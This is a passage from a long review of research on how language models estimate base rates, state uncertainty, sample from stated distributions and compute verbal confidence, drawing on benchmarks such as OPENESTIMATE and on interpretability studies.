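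Two studies of simulated populations suggest that such errors are common. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), GPT and Gemini models reproduced the broad health differences between Colorado and Mississippi but greatly understated the share of people without health insurance. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models produced simulated people whose depression scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that had a national benchmark. The Plečko benchmark doesn't score the overall level separately from the differences between groups, so it doesn't show which of the two a model gets wrong.

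The benchmark's results vary by dataset, and the models did best on the datasets covering arrests, the census, degrees and occupations. The exact tables behind the questions in three of these four are on official websites, so they may have been in the models' training data. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that two models had memorised the questions and found none, but a model could have learned a table without being trained on the benchmark's question about it.

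They also tried to teach models the shares by training them on text. A larger model wrote 2,500 short life stories based on real respondents to the drug-use survey, and another 2,500 based on a health survey. Each story mentioned the person's characteristics and answers, so the frequencies in the collection were approximately right. If token probabilities approach the frequencies in training text, further training on the stories should have helped, particularly with the first method. But Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did not improve consistently with that method. With the second method, Llama improved on six of ten low-dimensional drug-use tasks and Mistral on three, but both scored zero on all 33 high-dimensional ones.

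This is weak evidence against the log-loss argument. Dividing 2,500 people by age, sex, race and education leaves only a few people in many groups. The models also had to use stories about named people to answer a multiple-choice question about a population, and nothing in the training rewarded doing so.

### A degree of belief about a frequency

The second method keeps only the most probable band, so it can't distinguish a model that assigns nearly all its probability to "10%–15%" from one that spreads its probability over five bands and gives that one slightly more than the others. Capturing the difference requires a degree of belief about a frequency, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a base rate. The distribution's centre is the estimated rate, and its width is the uncertainty about that estimate.

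Statisticians often use the beta distribution to describe uncertainty about a share. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ (a + b) and becomes narrower as a + b grows. Beta(12, 88) and Beta(120, 880) both have a mean of 12 percent, but the first puts 95 percent of its probability between about 6 and 19 percent, and the second between about 10 and 14 percent. Someone who holds either distribution for the share of women with diabetes should give a 12 percent probability that a particular woman has it if they know nothing else about her, because only the mean matters for a single case.

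The width affects how much new evidence changes the estimate. Suppose a doctor tests ten randomly chosen women and four have diabetes. Updating a beta distribution adds the four to a and the other six to b. The first person's estimate rises to 16 ÷ 110, or 14.5 percent, and the second person's to only 124 ÷ 1,010, or 12.3 percent.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked models for distributions of this kind. The benchmark has 178 statistics: 74 from NHANES, 61 from Pitchbook, a database of company finance, and 43 from Glassdoor. A few describe a whole dataset. The rest describe a subset that meets one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Each condition had to shift the average by at least 5 percent. Published sources are unlikely to contain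 such figures, but a well-informed model could estimate them from related facts.

The model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. The instructions stressed that the distribution's width should represent uncertainty about the population figure, not variation among individuals. For example, adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but a large survey can estimate the average to within one kilogram.

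Renda and colleagues judged a model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with estimates based on a few records. They made each of the latter by combining a flat starting distribution with records drawn at random from the relevant part of the dataset. The first three rows below give the percentage of statistics for which o4-mini, one of the best models, came closer to the true figure than the record-based estimate did. For the last three rows, the researchers updated the model's distribution with the same records before comparing.

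| What competes with the sample | Source | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate alone | NHANES | 74.3 | 59.5 | 47.3 | 37.8 |
| Model's estimate alone | Pitchbook | 50.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Model's estimate alone | Glassdoor | 37.0 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Model's estimate plus the sample | NHANES | 70.4 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Model's estimate plus the sample | Pitchbook | 69.6 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
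| Model's estimate plus the sample | Glassdoor | 71.4 | 69.0 | 68.1 | 70.5 |

On health, the model's estimate was about as accurate as a sample of 10 to 20 people, but on jobs it was less accurate than a sample of five records. The Pitchbook figures hardly change with sample size, perhaps because a few very large companies dominate the averages and even a sample of 30 records usually misses them. Across all models and sources, Renda and colleagues found that an estimate was about as accurate as a sample of five records.

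Five records are very few for estimating a prevalence. If 12 percent of people have a disease, a random sample of five will most often include nobody who has it. An estimate that starts from a flat distribution and uses five records would be off by about 11 percentage points on average. Still, the last three rows show that a model's estimate is usually a better starting point than a flat distribution. It helps least on health once there are 30 records.

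To test calibration, Renda and colleagues divided each stated distribution into four parts of equal probability. The true figure should fall into each part 25 percent of the time. It fell into the lowest part too often for every model, so the models tended to overestimate. For company finance it also fell into the highest part too often, a sign that the distributions were too narrow.

They also used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability that the figure is at most x and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), integrated over all x. A lower score is better. The score of o4-mini was 1.17 times that of the five-record baseline on health, 1.01 times on company finance and 2.42 times on jobs. On health, the model's central estimate beat the baseline three times out of four, but its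 distributions were worse overall, presumably because it did badly when it lost.

On health, models' errors tended to be larger where they expressed more uncertainty by giving a wider distribution, but this relationship was unreliable for jobs and company finance. Changing the instructions, the randomness setting or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

### Intervals that are too narrow

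The newer models that Hobor and colleagues tested did much worse on this point. The models had to give a 95 percent interval with each estimate, which is a range that should contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. Their intervals contained it between 9 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 43 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 10 percent.

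Renda and colleagues had found that, for health and jobs, over 80 percent of the true figures fell within two standard deviations of the mean of the best models' distributions. This range corresponds to a 95 percent interval if the distribution is normal. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but both drew on NHANES and Glassdoor, and the gap between their results is large.

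The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval" in at least one prompt, and in published statistics that phrase usually describes a survey's sampling error, which may be a point or two either way. A model that has learned from such intervals would state a narrow one even if its estimate was unreliable. Renda and colleagues instead asked the model to explain its uncertainty before giving any numbers. Neither study tested this explanation, and the too-narrow distributions for company finance show that careful wording does not fully solve the problem.

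Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals using conformal prediction. On 30 percent of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval and took about the 95th percentile of these ratios. They then used it as a multiplier on the remaining questions, which brought most models close to 95 percent coverage. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as making the intervals two to five times as wide, but its formula adds the multiplied width on both sides of the estimate, so they become four to ten times as wide. With a multiplier of 2, an interval of 10 to 14 percent around an estimate of 12 would become 4 to 20 percent. With a multiplier of 5, it would become 0 to 32 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

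Asking a model several times, or asking a second model, may not reduce the error. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this on two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions were about regression coefficients, which measure how much an outcome such as a house price changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. The errors were nearly the same every time, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

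Averaging 20 answers does little to reduce error when their errors are highly correlated. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95 with one another, the variance of their average is 0.95 + 0.05 ÷ 20, or about 95 percent of the variance of a single error. If the errors were independent, it would be 5 percent. Zou and Liu also found the models' stated uncertainty unreliable, with intervals that contained the true value anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the time. These findings concern regression coefficients rather than base rates, and models may well share fewer errors about a simple prevalence. But models that learned from much the same text would be expected to repeat one another's mistakes there too.

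### Filling in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events with arrows from causes or conditions to whatever depends on them. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. A medical network might contain the probability of lung cancer among smokers and among non-smokers. The table entries are base rates for narrow reference classes, and experts often supply them because data are scarce.

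Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave models the structure of 80 published Bayesian networks and had them fill in the probability tables (*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*). They then measured the KL divergence of each completed network from the published one. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3.

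Here too, asking for the probability outright worked better than reading it off token probabilities, which did worse than random numbers. This would be expected from a model that puts nearly all the probability on its best guess, because KL divergence heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something that does happen. When asked outright, all the non-reasoning models did better than a baseline that gives every outcome equal probability. Asking about one outcome at a time usually gave better results than asking for the whole distribution at once.

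As a control, Nafar and colleagues swapped the names of events, so a question about lung cancer among smokers might become one about construction time given lung cancer. The models' answers to these altered questions were only slightly better than random numbers, which shows that the models had relied on the meaning of the original questions. However, equal probabilities are a weak baseline, and some of the published probabilities may come partly from expert judgment rather than measurement. The networks are also public, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

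They went on to combine the models' answers with data. If a model gives an outcome the probability q, and the outcome occurs in c of n observed cases, the combined estimate is

p = (αq + c) ÷ (α + n)

α is the number of observations the model's answer counts as. With q = 0.12 and α = 100, this is equivalent to updating a Beta(12, 88) prior. Unlike in OPENESTIMATE, the model supplies only the centre of the distribution, and the researchers choose its width. That may be an advantage, because the models' own widths are unreliable.

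GPT-4o's answers combined with three observations came closer to the published networks than 30 observations alone. The benefit shrank with more data, and with 10,000 observations the data alone did best. The researchers also used networks to classify cases in nine real datasets, with only ten examples for estimating the probabilities. Adding GPT-4o's answers raised the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another.

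### Looking the figure up

Giving a model a search tool has not raised scores much in the tests so far, even though surveys publish many of these statistics. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana use, and it scored zero on all 11 again. The model may still have become more accurate, because the score can't fall below zero. A model whose error shrank from 40 points to 26 would still score zero if the baseline was off by 25.

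Hobor and colleagues' comparison does not have this problem. They reported results for four models on up to 100 questions, with at most five searches for each. Search made the estimates worse overall, and estimates with search were closer to the truth in only 40 percent of comparisons. The median error rose by 140 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference, measured on 32 questions, was not statistically significant.

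The researchers suggest that search disrupts models that already have good internal knowledge. This explanation fits Gemini better than Sonnet, whose median error on the full set of questions was about 80 percent even without search. Another possible explanation is that search returns figures for the wrong reference class. No source prints the exact figures needed, so a search would tend to return one for a different year, a wider age group or the whole country. A model that copied that figure could end up further from the truth than if it had used its own estimate. The results were worst for NHANES, where many questions concern a particular subgroup in 2017–2018.

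*StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots often gave plausible but wrong figures for official statistics. It proposes that AI tools query the official databases directly. This would remove most recall errors, but the tool would still have to pick the table and the population that match the user's question.

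## Whether a model's answers follow the chances it states

Suppose a user tells a model that a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and asks it for one word, "heads" or "tails". If the user wants the model's best guess, the model should always say "heads". For the same reason, if 25 percent of 16-year-olds have tried marijuana, it should always answer "no" when asked whether an unspecified 16-year-old has. But if the user wants the model to stand in for the coin, for example in a game or a simulation, it should answer at random and say "heads" in about 70 of every 100 separate conversations.

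| What the model does | As a best guess | As a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "heads" | right | wrong |
| Says "heads" in 70 percent of conversations | worse than always saying "heads" | right |
| Says whichever word the prompt mentions last | wrong | wrong |

A single draw can't show whether a model follows the chances it states, so researchers have to repeat the request many times or look at the token probabilities. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) distinguishes the distribution a task asks for, the token probabilities and the distribution of the results. If the model has to answer with its first word, the results come directly from the token probabilities, so a task that asks for "heads" 70 percent of the time requires a token probability of 0.7 for "heads". A model that reasons first can produce the same results with a token probability near 1 for the final word each time, if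 its reasoning leads to "heads" in 70 percent of conversations.

Fairly recent models are still bad at random draws. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to simulate a fair coin toss in several languages. GPT 5.1 came close to an even split in Chinese, at 54 to 46, but was highly skewed in French and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "tails" almost every time in Chinese, English and Spanish, and favoured "heads" in French. These skewed answers are wrong because the prompt asked for a simulation, and a fair coin lands on each side about half the time. They would do no harm if the user wanted only a guess, since heads and tails are equally likely.

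### When the prompt fixes the chances

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities follow the numbers in a prompt. In one example, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply its colour. The chance of red is 50.3 percent, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent.

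Whether that is a mistake depends on the request. It is nearly ideal as a guess, because red is slightly more likely. Lewis's Principal Principle requires someone who knows the contents of the bag to believe to degree 0.503 that the marble is red, but it doesn't determine which word they should say. Lovering and colleagues call it a normative assumption that token probabilities should match the chances. The assumption is fair for their chat models, because most of the prompts told the model to produce words with probabilities that correspond to the numbers in the text. This is an oddly worded request for a random draw, and a model that answers in one word can only satisfy it through its token probabilities.

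The assumption is less secure for models with only pretraining, which were given the bare sentence. Log loss would push them towards 50.3 percent only if their training text contained many such sentences about real draws. They also put only 30 to 54 percent of their probability on the two colours, so there is little to judge them on.

The chat models did poorly when their answers were treated as random draws. The study scored twelve models from 2023 and 2024 by the distance between their probabilities and the correct ones. GPT-4o averaged 0.40 on the marble problems, which means its probability for each colour was off by about 28 percentage points. A rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous colour would be off by about 11 points, making it more accurate than every model.

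The effects of word order and word identity are more serious because they are errors under either request. In one set of 100 problems, the prompt named purple first and white second, and white was the more common colour in half of them. GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on "purple" in all 100. When the prompt named white first, the model tended to choose the more common colour. Llama-3.1-8B often chose the colour named second, regardless of which was more common. GPT-4o mostly favoured the more common colour, so much of its error would disappear if the user had wanted a guess.

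People are also bad at drawing at random, so a model that learned to toss coins from what people write would have had poor examples. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers and three OpenAI models play a coin game in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable. A statistical test found no sign of a pattern in 7 percent of the volunteers' sequences, 19 percent of GPT-4o's, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 98 percent of those from a random number generator.

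### Recognising a distribution and sampling from it

A model can fail to draw samples correctly even when it can recognize a correct set. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Llama-3.1-70B and eleven imaginary coins, whose chances of giving a 1 rather than a 0 were spaced evenly from 0 to 1. A Python program produced 100 draws from each coin. The researchers then paired every set of draws with every coin and asked the model whether the set came from that coin. The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins, but it sometimes rejected the right one because 100 draws rarely match a coin's chances exactly.

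Next, the model produced its own 100 draws for each coin and judged them the same way. It recognised the right coin much less often, except for the two coins that always give the same result. Its draws contained too many ones. The same model judged both sets of draws, so the drop must come from the draws themselves. Each recognition question has a correct answer, and chat models get most of their training on tasks of that kind.

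The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When the prompt gave only the chance of a 1, the share of ones differed from the target by 25 percentage points on average over 101 targets. When it gave the chances of both outcomes, the difference was 12 points with the best wording. But the best wording varied among the four models tested, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in GPT-4o. Asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it answered only B. Always choosing the more likely option would be correct if the task were to guess the outcome. The model also described the distribution correctly when asked, but that is weak evidence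 of knowledge because the prompt had already given the two numbers.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can't fix this. Temperature divides the difference between the log probabilities of two answers. For a 70/30 split, that difference should be log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, but for some targets it was more than 14. Reducing 14 to 0.85 would require a temperature of nearly 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

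Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training that follows pretraining. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. The average error over five targets was 0.20 for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the chat version. Llama and Mistral models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. In OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage, the error rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. More pretraining on code did not increase the error in Qwen.

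The bonus for typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in human preferences could account for some of this. With an exponent of 5, it would turn a 70/30 split into 99/1. But the Mistral model reportedly had no training on human preferences, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. Training on example answers may be enough to make a model favour a single answer.

Some failures don't look like guessing the more likely outcome. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and it gave "heads" a probability of 68 percent. That probability would have been 0.5 percent if the model had followed the stated chances, and close to zero if it had guessed the more likely side.

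### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues proposed a remedy based on rejection sampling, a standard method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. In their version, the model never produces the draw itself:

1. An ordinary program proposes a 1 or a 0, each with probability 0.5.
2. A prompt gives the model the target distribution, the proposal distribution and the proposed value.
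3. The model reasons in words and answers T to accept the value or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps an accepted value. If the model rejects the value, the program proposes another.

Let P(x) be the target probability of the value x and Q(x) the probability of proposing it. The correct probability of accepting x is

A(x) = P(x) ÷ (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x) ÷ Q(x), which keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1. Suppose the target is 70 percent ones. Then M is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept a 1 with probability 0.7 ÷ (1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and a 0 with probability 0.3 ÷ (1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 are ones, all of which it accepts. It also accepts about 214 of the 500 zeros. Ones then make up 500 of 714 accepted values, or 70 percent.

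The model still has to choose at random when the program proposes a 0, and there is no reason to expect it to accept exactly 3/7 of the time. The procedure helps because the program supplies much of the randomness. Half of the proposals are ones, which the model should always accept. If it accepts zeros with probability a, the share of ones is 1 ÷ (1 + a), so an error in a changes the final share by a smaller amount.

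| Zeros accepted | Error in accepting zeros (points) | Ones among accepted values | Error in the result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.9% (3/7) | 0 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 66.7% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 17.1 | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 57.1 | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| 0% | 42.9 | 100.0% | 30.0 |

Small errors shrink by about half at this target. In general, if the likelier outcome has probability p, they shrink by a factor of roughly p². The reduction is greatest when p is near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the model should accept everything, so it has no random choice to make. The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. A model that always rejects zeros produces only ones, just like a model that always answers 1 when asked directly.

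The method worked fairly well. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average error across all targets and four wordings fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The other three models, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, also improved.

Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement to the algorithm rather than the wording of the prompt, but their test supports this less clearly. They removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1 and choosing targets for which the model should sometimes reject it. The error was then 12 points, so the new wording alone seemed to account for more than half of the improvement. The model's reasoning often left out M, which in the example above would mean accepting zeros 60 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model to include M, the error without outside randomness rose to 18 points, while the error with the full procedure was still only 7. The algorithm's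 benefit therefore seems more robust than that of the wording.

A program that can propose values at random could also make the final draw, and for a coin with a stated chance, that is the better solution. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* that models of that time could often name a distribution but not sample from it, and that they did better when they wrote code. However, in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models with a Python tool remained strongly biased, possibly because the tool kept starting its random number generator from the same point. Gemini-3-Pro became much more reliable when the prompt told it to start the generator from the current time.

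*String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a method that needs no tool. The model writes a string of random-looking characters and calculates its answer from them. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 characters and added up their character codes, taking an even total as heads and an odd total as tails. The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Even if each code had only a 10 percent chance of being odd, independently of the others, the chance of an odd total from 32 codes would be within 0.1 percentage points of 50 percent. But if the model wrote much the same string every time, the answer would hardly vary.

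Arabi and colleagues instead changed the model's probabilities by further training. The model makes a group of draws, and each draw gets a reward of

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other draws with that outcome)

If the target for heads is 70 percent and 90 percent of the other draws are heads, another "heads" gets −0.4 and a "tails" gets about +0.4. For the coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads, training lowered the probability of "heads" from 68 to 4 percent, which is still eight times the correct value.

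### Simulated survey populations

Researchers sometimes replace survey respondents with a model that plays many different people. The combined answers are realistic only if the model samples each answer with the same probability that a person of that kind would give it. If 70 percent of people in every demographic group agree with a statement, a model that correctly guesses each person's most likely answer will produce a population in which everyone agrees.

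Jang and colleagues found this kind of loss when GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions as people with given demographic characteristics. They repeated some of the requests 50 times, and in 57 percent of cases the simulated person gave the same answer every time. The simulated results had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers cut the distance to 0.22. Plečko and colleagues likewise got better results by asking for a share directly than by inferring it from an answer. The prompt used by Jang and colleagues did not contain the correct figures, so their result is better evidence of knowledge than the 70/30 test. Changing the order of the options and the wording between calls reduced the error of the simulated respondents by 21 percent, but it remained well above 0.22.

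*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, an audit of mental-health simulations, is harder to classify because it told the models to rely on the statistical likelihood of symptoms in a demographic group, which could mean simulating either a typical member or a random one. It described people from 120 groups to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, and had each model fill in a depression questionnaire 30 times for each group and each of two wordings, for a total of 28,800 responses.

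The responses are inaccurate both as guesses and as random draws. As guesses, they are too high. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 24, the most common score among US adults is 0 and the median is 2. Among the simulated people who were not transgender, the group the audit could compare with national data, the most common score was 8 and the median was 7. As draws, too many reached the usual threshold for treatment (18.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent of adults), but none of the 14,400 was in the severe range, where a random sample of adults of that size would have had about 86.

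The audit also counts as a failure that two responses for the same description fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. This is a problem for a clinician who wants one assessment, but not necessarily for a simulation. Based on the audit's national figures, two randomly chosen adults would fall into different categories about 38 percent of the time. Two members of the same demographic group might differ somewhat less often, but the responses in a faithful simulation would still have to vary a good deal.

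Differences between groups were unreliable as well. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults in the national data, while the simulated gap was −0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Population Fidelity* examined this sort of error with the World Values Survey, using six open models, GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model for reference. It measures three things:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's and the survey's distribution of answers in each group.
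- Adaptability compares how much groups differ from one another in the model's answers and in the survey.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences, so it is high if the same pairs of groups are far apart in both. Negative values count as zero.

Median accuracy was 0.83, below that of the study's baseline, which gives every group the same average answers and scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. The baseline equalled or beat the model in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method. Because it makes all groups identical, it scores zero for adaptability. The models' answers did differ between groups, but median structure was only 0.06.

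Guessing could explain part of this. The prompts asked the model to answer as one person, and if it gave the most likely answer each time, two groups with the same most common answer would look identical. Sampling full answers at a temperature of 0.7 also made them less varied, because it turns a 70/30 split in token probabilities into 77/23. Reading the distribution directly from the token probabilities avoids that distortion, but the main results were similar.

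Guessing does not explain why the models' answers differed between the wrong groups. In nine of the 52 combinations that used the newer models as released, groups differed more than in the survey, but the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of these. Further training on Mexican survey answers brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's, but the structure within Mexico hardly changed.

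## How a model produces a statement of its own confidence

When a chat model says that it is 70 percent confident, it generates the "70" the same way it generates any other text, so the number may not come from an assessment of the answer. Researchers therefore compare stated confidence with three other signals: the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, the probability it assigns to "true" when asked to judge the answer, and how often it gives the same answer when asked the question repeatedly.

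### Four signals for one answer

In the earlier example, the model answers that "about 12 percent" of 45-year-old women with a body mass index of 32 have diabetes. This answer counts as correct if it is within two percentage points of the survey figure. All values are invented.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the question and the answer | the probability of writing exactly that answer | 0.16 |
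| Probability of "true" | the question, the answer and a request to judge it | the token probability of "true" relative to "false" | 0.60 |
| Agreement | the question alone, ten more times | the share of new answers that match | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | the question, the answer and a request for a confidence | a number or phrase | 0.70 |

The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "about" has a probability of 0.5, "12" has a probability of 0.35 after "about", and "percent" has a probability of 0.9 after "about 12", the product is 0.16. This product measures how likely the model is to write that exact text, so it falls with every extra word. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which for these three tokens is the cube root of the product, 0.54. Neither figure includes the probability of other wordings, such as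 "one in eight". Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because each option can be a single token.

To get the probability of "true", researchers show the model the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. If "true" has a token probability of 0.48 and "false" has 0.32, dividing the first by their sum gives 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 0.60. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes this as a way to extend token-based confidence to open-ended questions. The answer's wording matters less with this method, since "one in eight" should get about the same value as "12 percent". But a model that tends to call every answer true will get high values regardless of the answer.

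Measuring agreement requires deciding what counts as the same answer. Suppose the ten new answers are 12 four times and 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 and 20 once each. Four match exactly, but eight lie within two points of 12. Agreement measures how stable the answer is, so a model that has learned a single outdated figure would repeat it every time and get a perfect score.

Stated confidence is the only one of the four signals that a user sees in an ordinary conversation. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the number could come from an evaluation of the answer, from the answer's token probabilities, or from what people usually write in that position. The stated number also has token probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for "70" and 0.3 for "80", but these measure how likely the model is to state each number, not how likely the answer is to be right.

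Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared confidence signals from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. They had no access to token probabilities, so they obtained each model's judgement of truth by asking it, in a second request, to state the probability that its answer was true.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
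|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of truth, stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three new answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst, partly because three new answers allow only four values, so many pairs tie, and partly because the models sometimes repeated their mistakes. All three new answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the order of the other two signals is uncertain. Rewording the second request while keeping the answer the same changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4 to 9 percent of answers across an 80 percent threshold.

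These results are unusually good for stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters report that studies up to 2025 consistently found token-based measures better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence stored after the answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position, using that position and earlier ones but not later ones. The activations at the end of an answer therefore can't depend on a later request for a confidence rating.

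Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model computes the confidence it states. They prompted Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and store the result for later.

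The experiments suggest that the model stores its confidence at the line break after the answer. In one, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from the line break after a low-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged, and the opposite swap raised it. Neither swaps between answers of similar confidence nor swaps one token later produced these shifts.

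The researchers then cut connections between positions to trace how information reaches the rating. In a short prompt, cutting the rating off from the line break changed up to 21 percent of ratings, compared with about 10 percent for a control position. Cutting the rating off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20 percent of ratings, and the effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

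These effects are modest. In a longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the rating had no effect, perhaps because information could still reach the rating through the more than a hundred tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant pathway but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral Small, the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

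The stored evaluation is more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Stated confidence was nevertheless no more accurate than the answer's average log token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

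Even if a model's activations contain information about its accuracy, its stated confidence may not reflect that information. Miao and Ungar tested this in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They had each model answer every question 50 times, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the share of correct answers. In the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence.

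Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The weights of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely errors but doesn't use it when stating a number. The right angle alone doesn't prove this, because the activations are correlated with one another, so two such probes can still make similar predictions.

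A comparison of average activations gave more mixed results. When the model rated its confidence without answering, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Asking for both at once may therefore make the confidence rating worse, although this result comes from one small model without chat training.

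The researchers could also change the stated number by adding or subtracting the confidence direction. On trivia questions, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence from 48 percent to as low as 18 percent or as high as 88 percent. The researchers then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to move the number for each question, and report that calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. They had trained the probe on graded answers, so this shows that the activations contained useful information, but not that the model could have used it unaided.

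*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes inflated stated confidence to particular circuits, which are groups of internal components that work together. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one. A circuit that assessed truth should have responded to the correction. The paper concludes that the circuit's output depends on the answer the model has committed to, but depends little on whether that answer is correct.

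### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B can decline to answer when they are unsure, as people can. Each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

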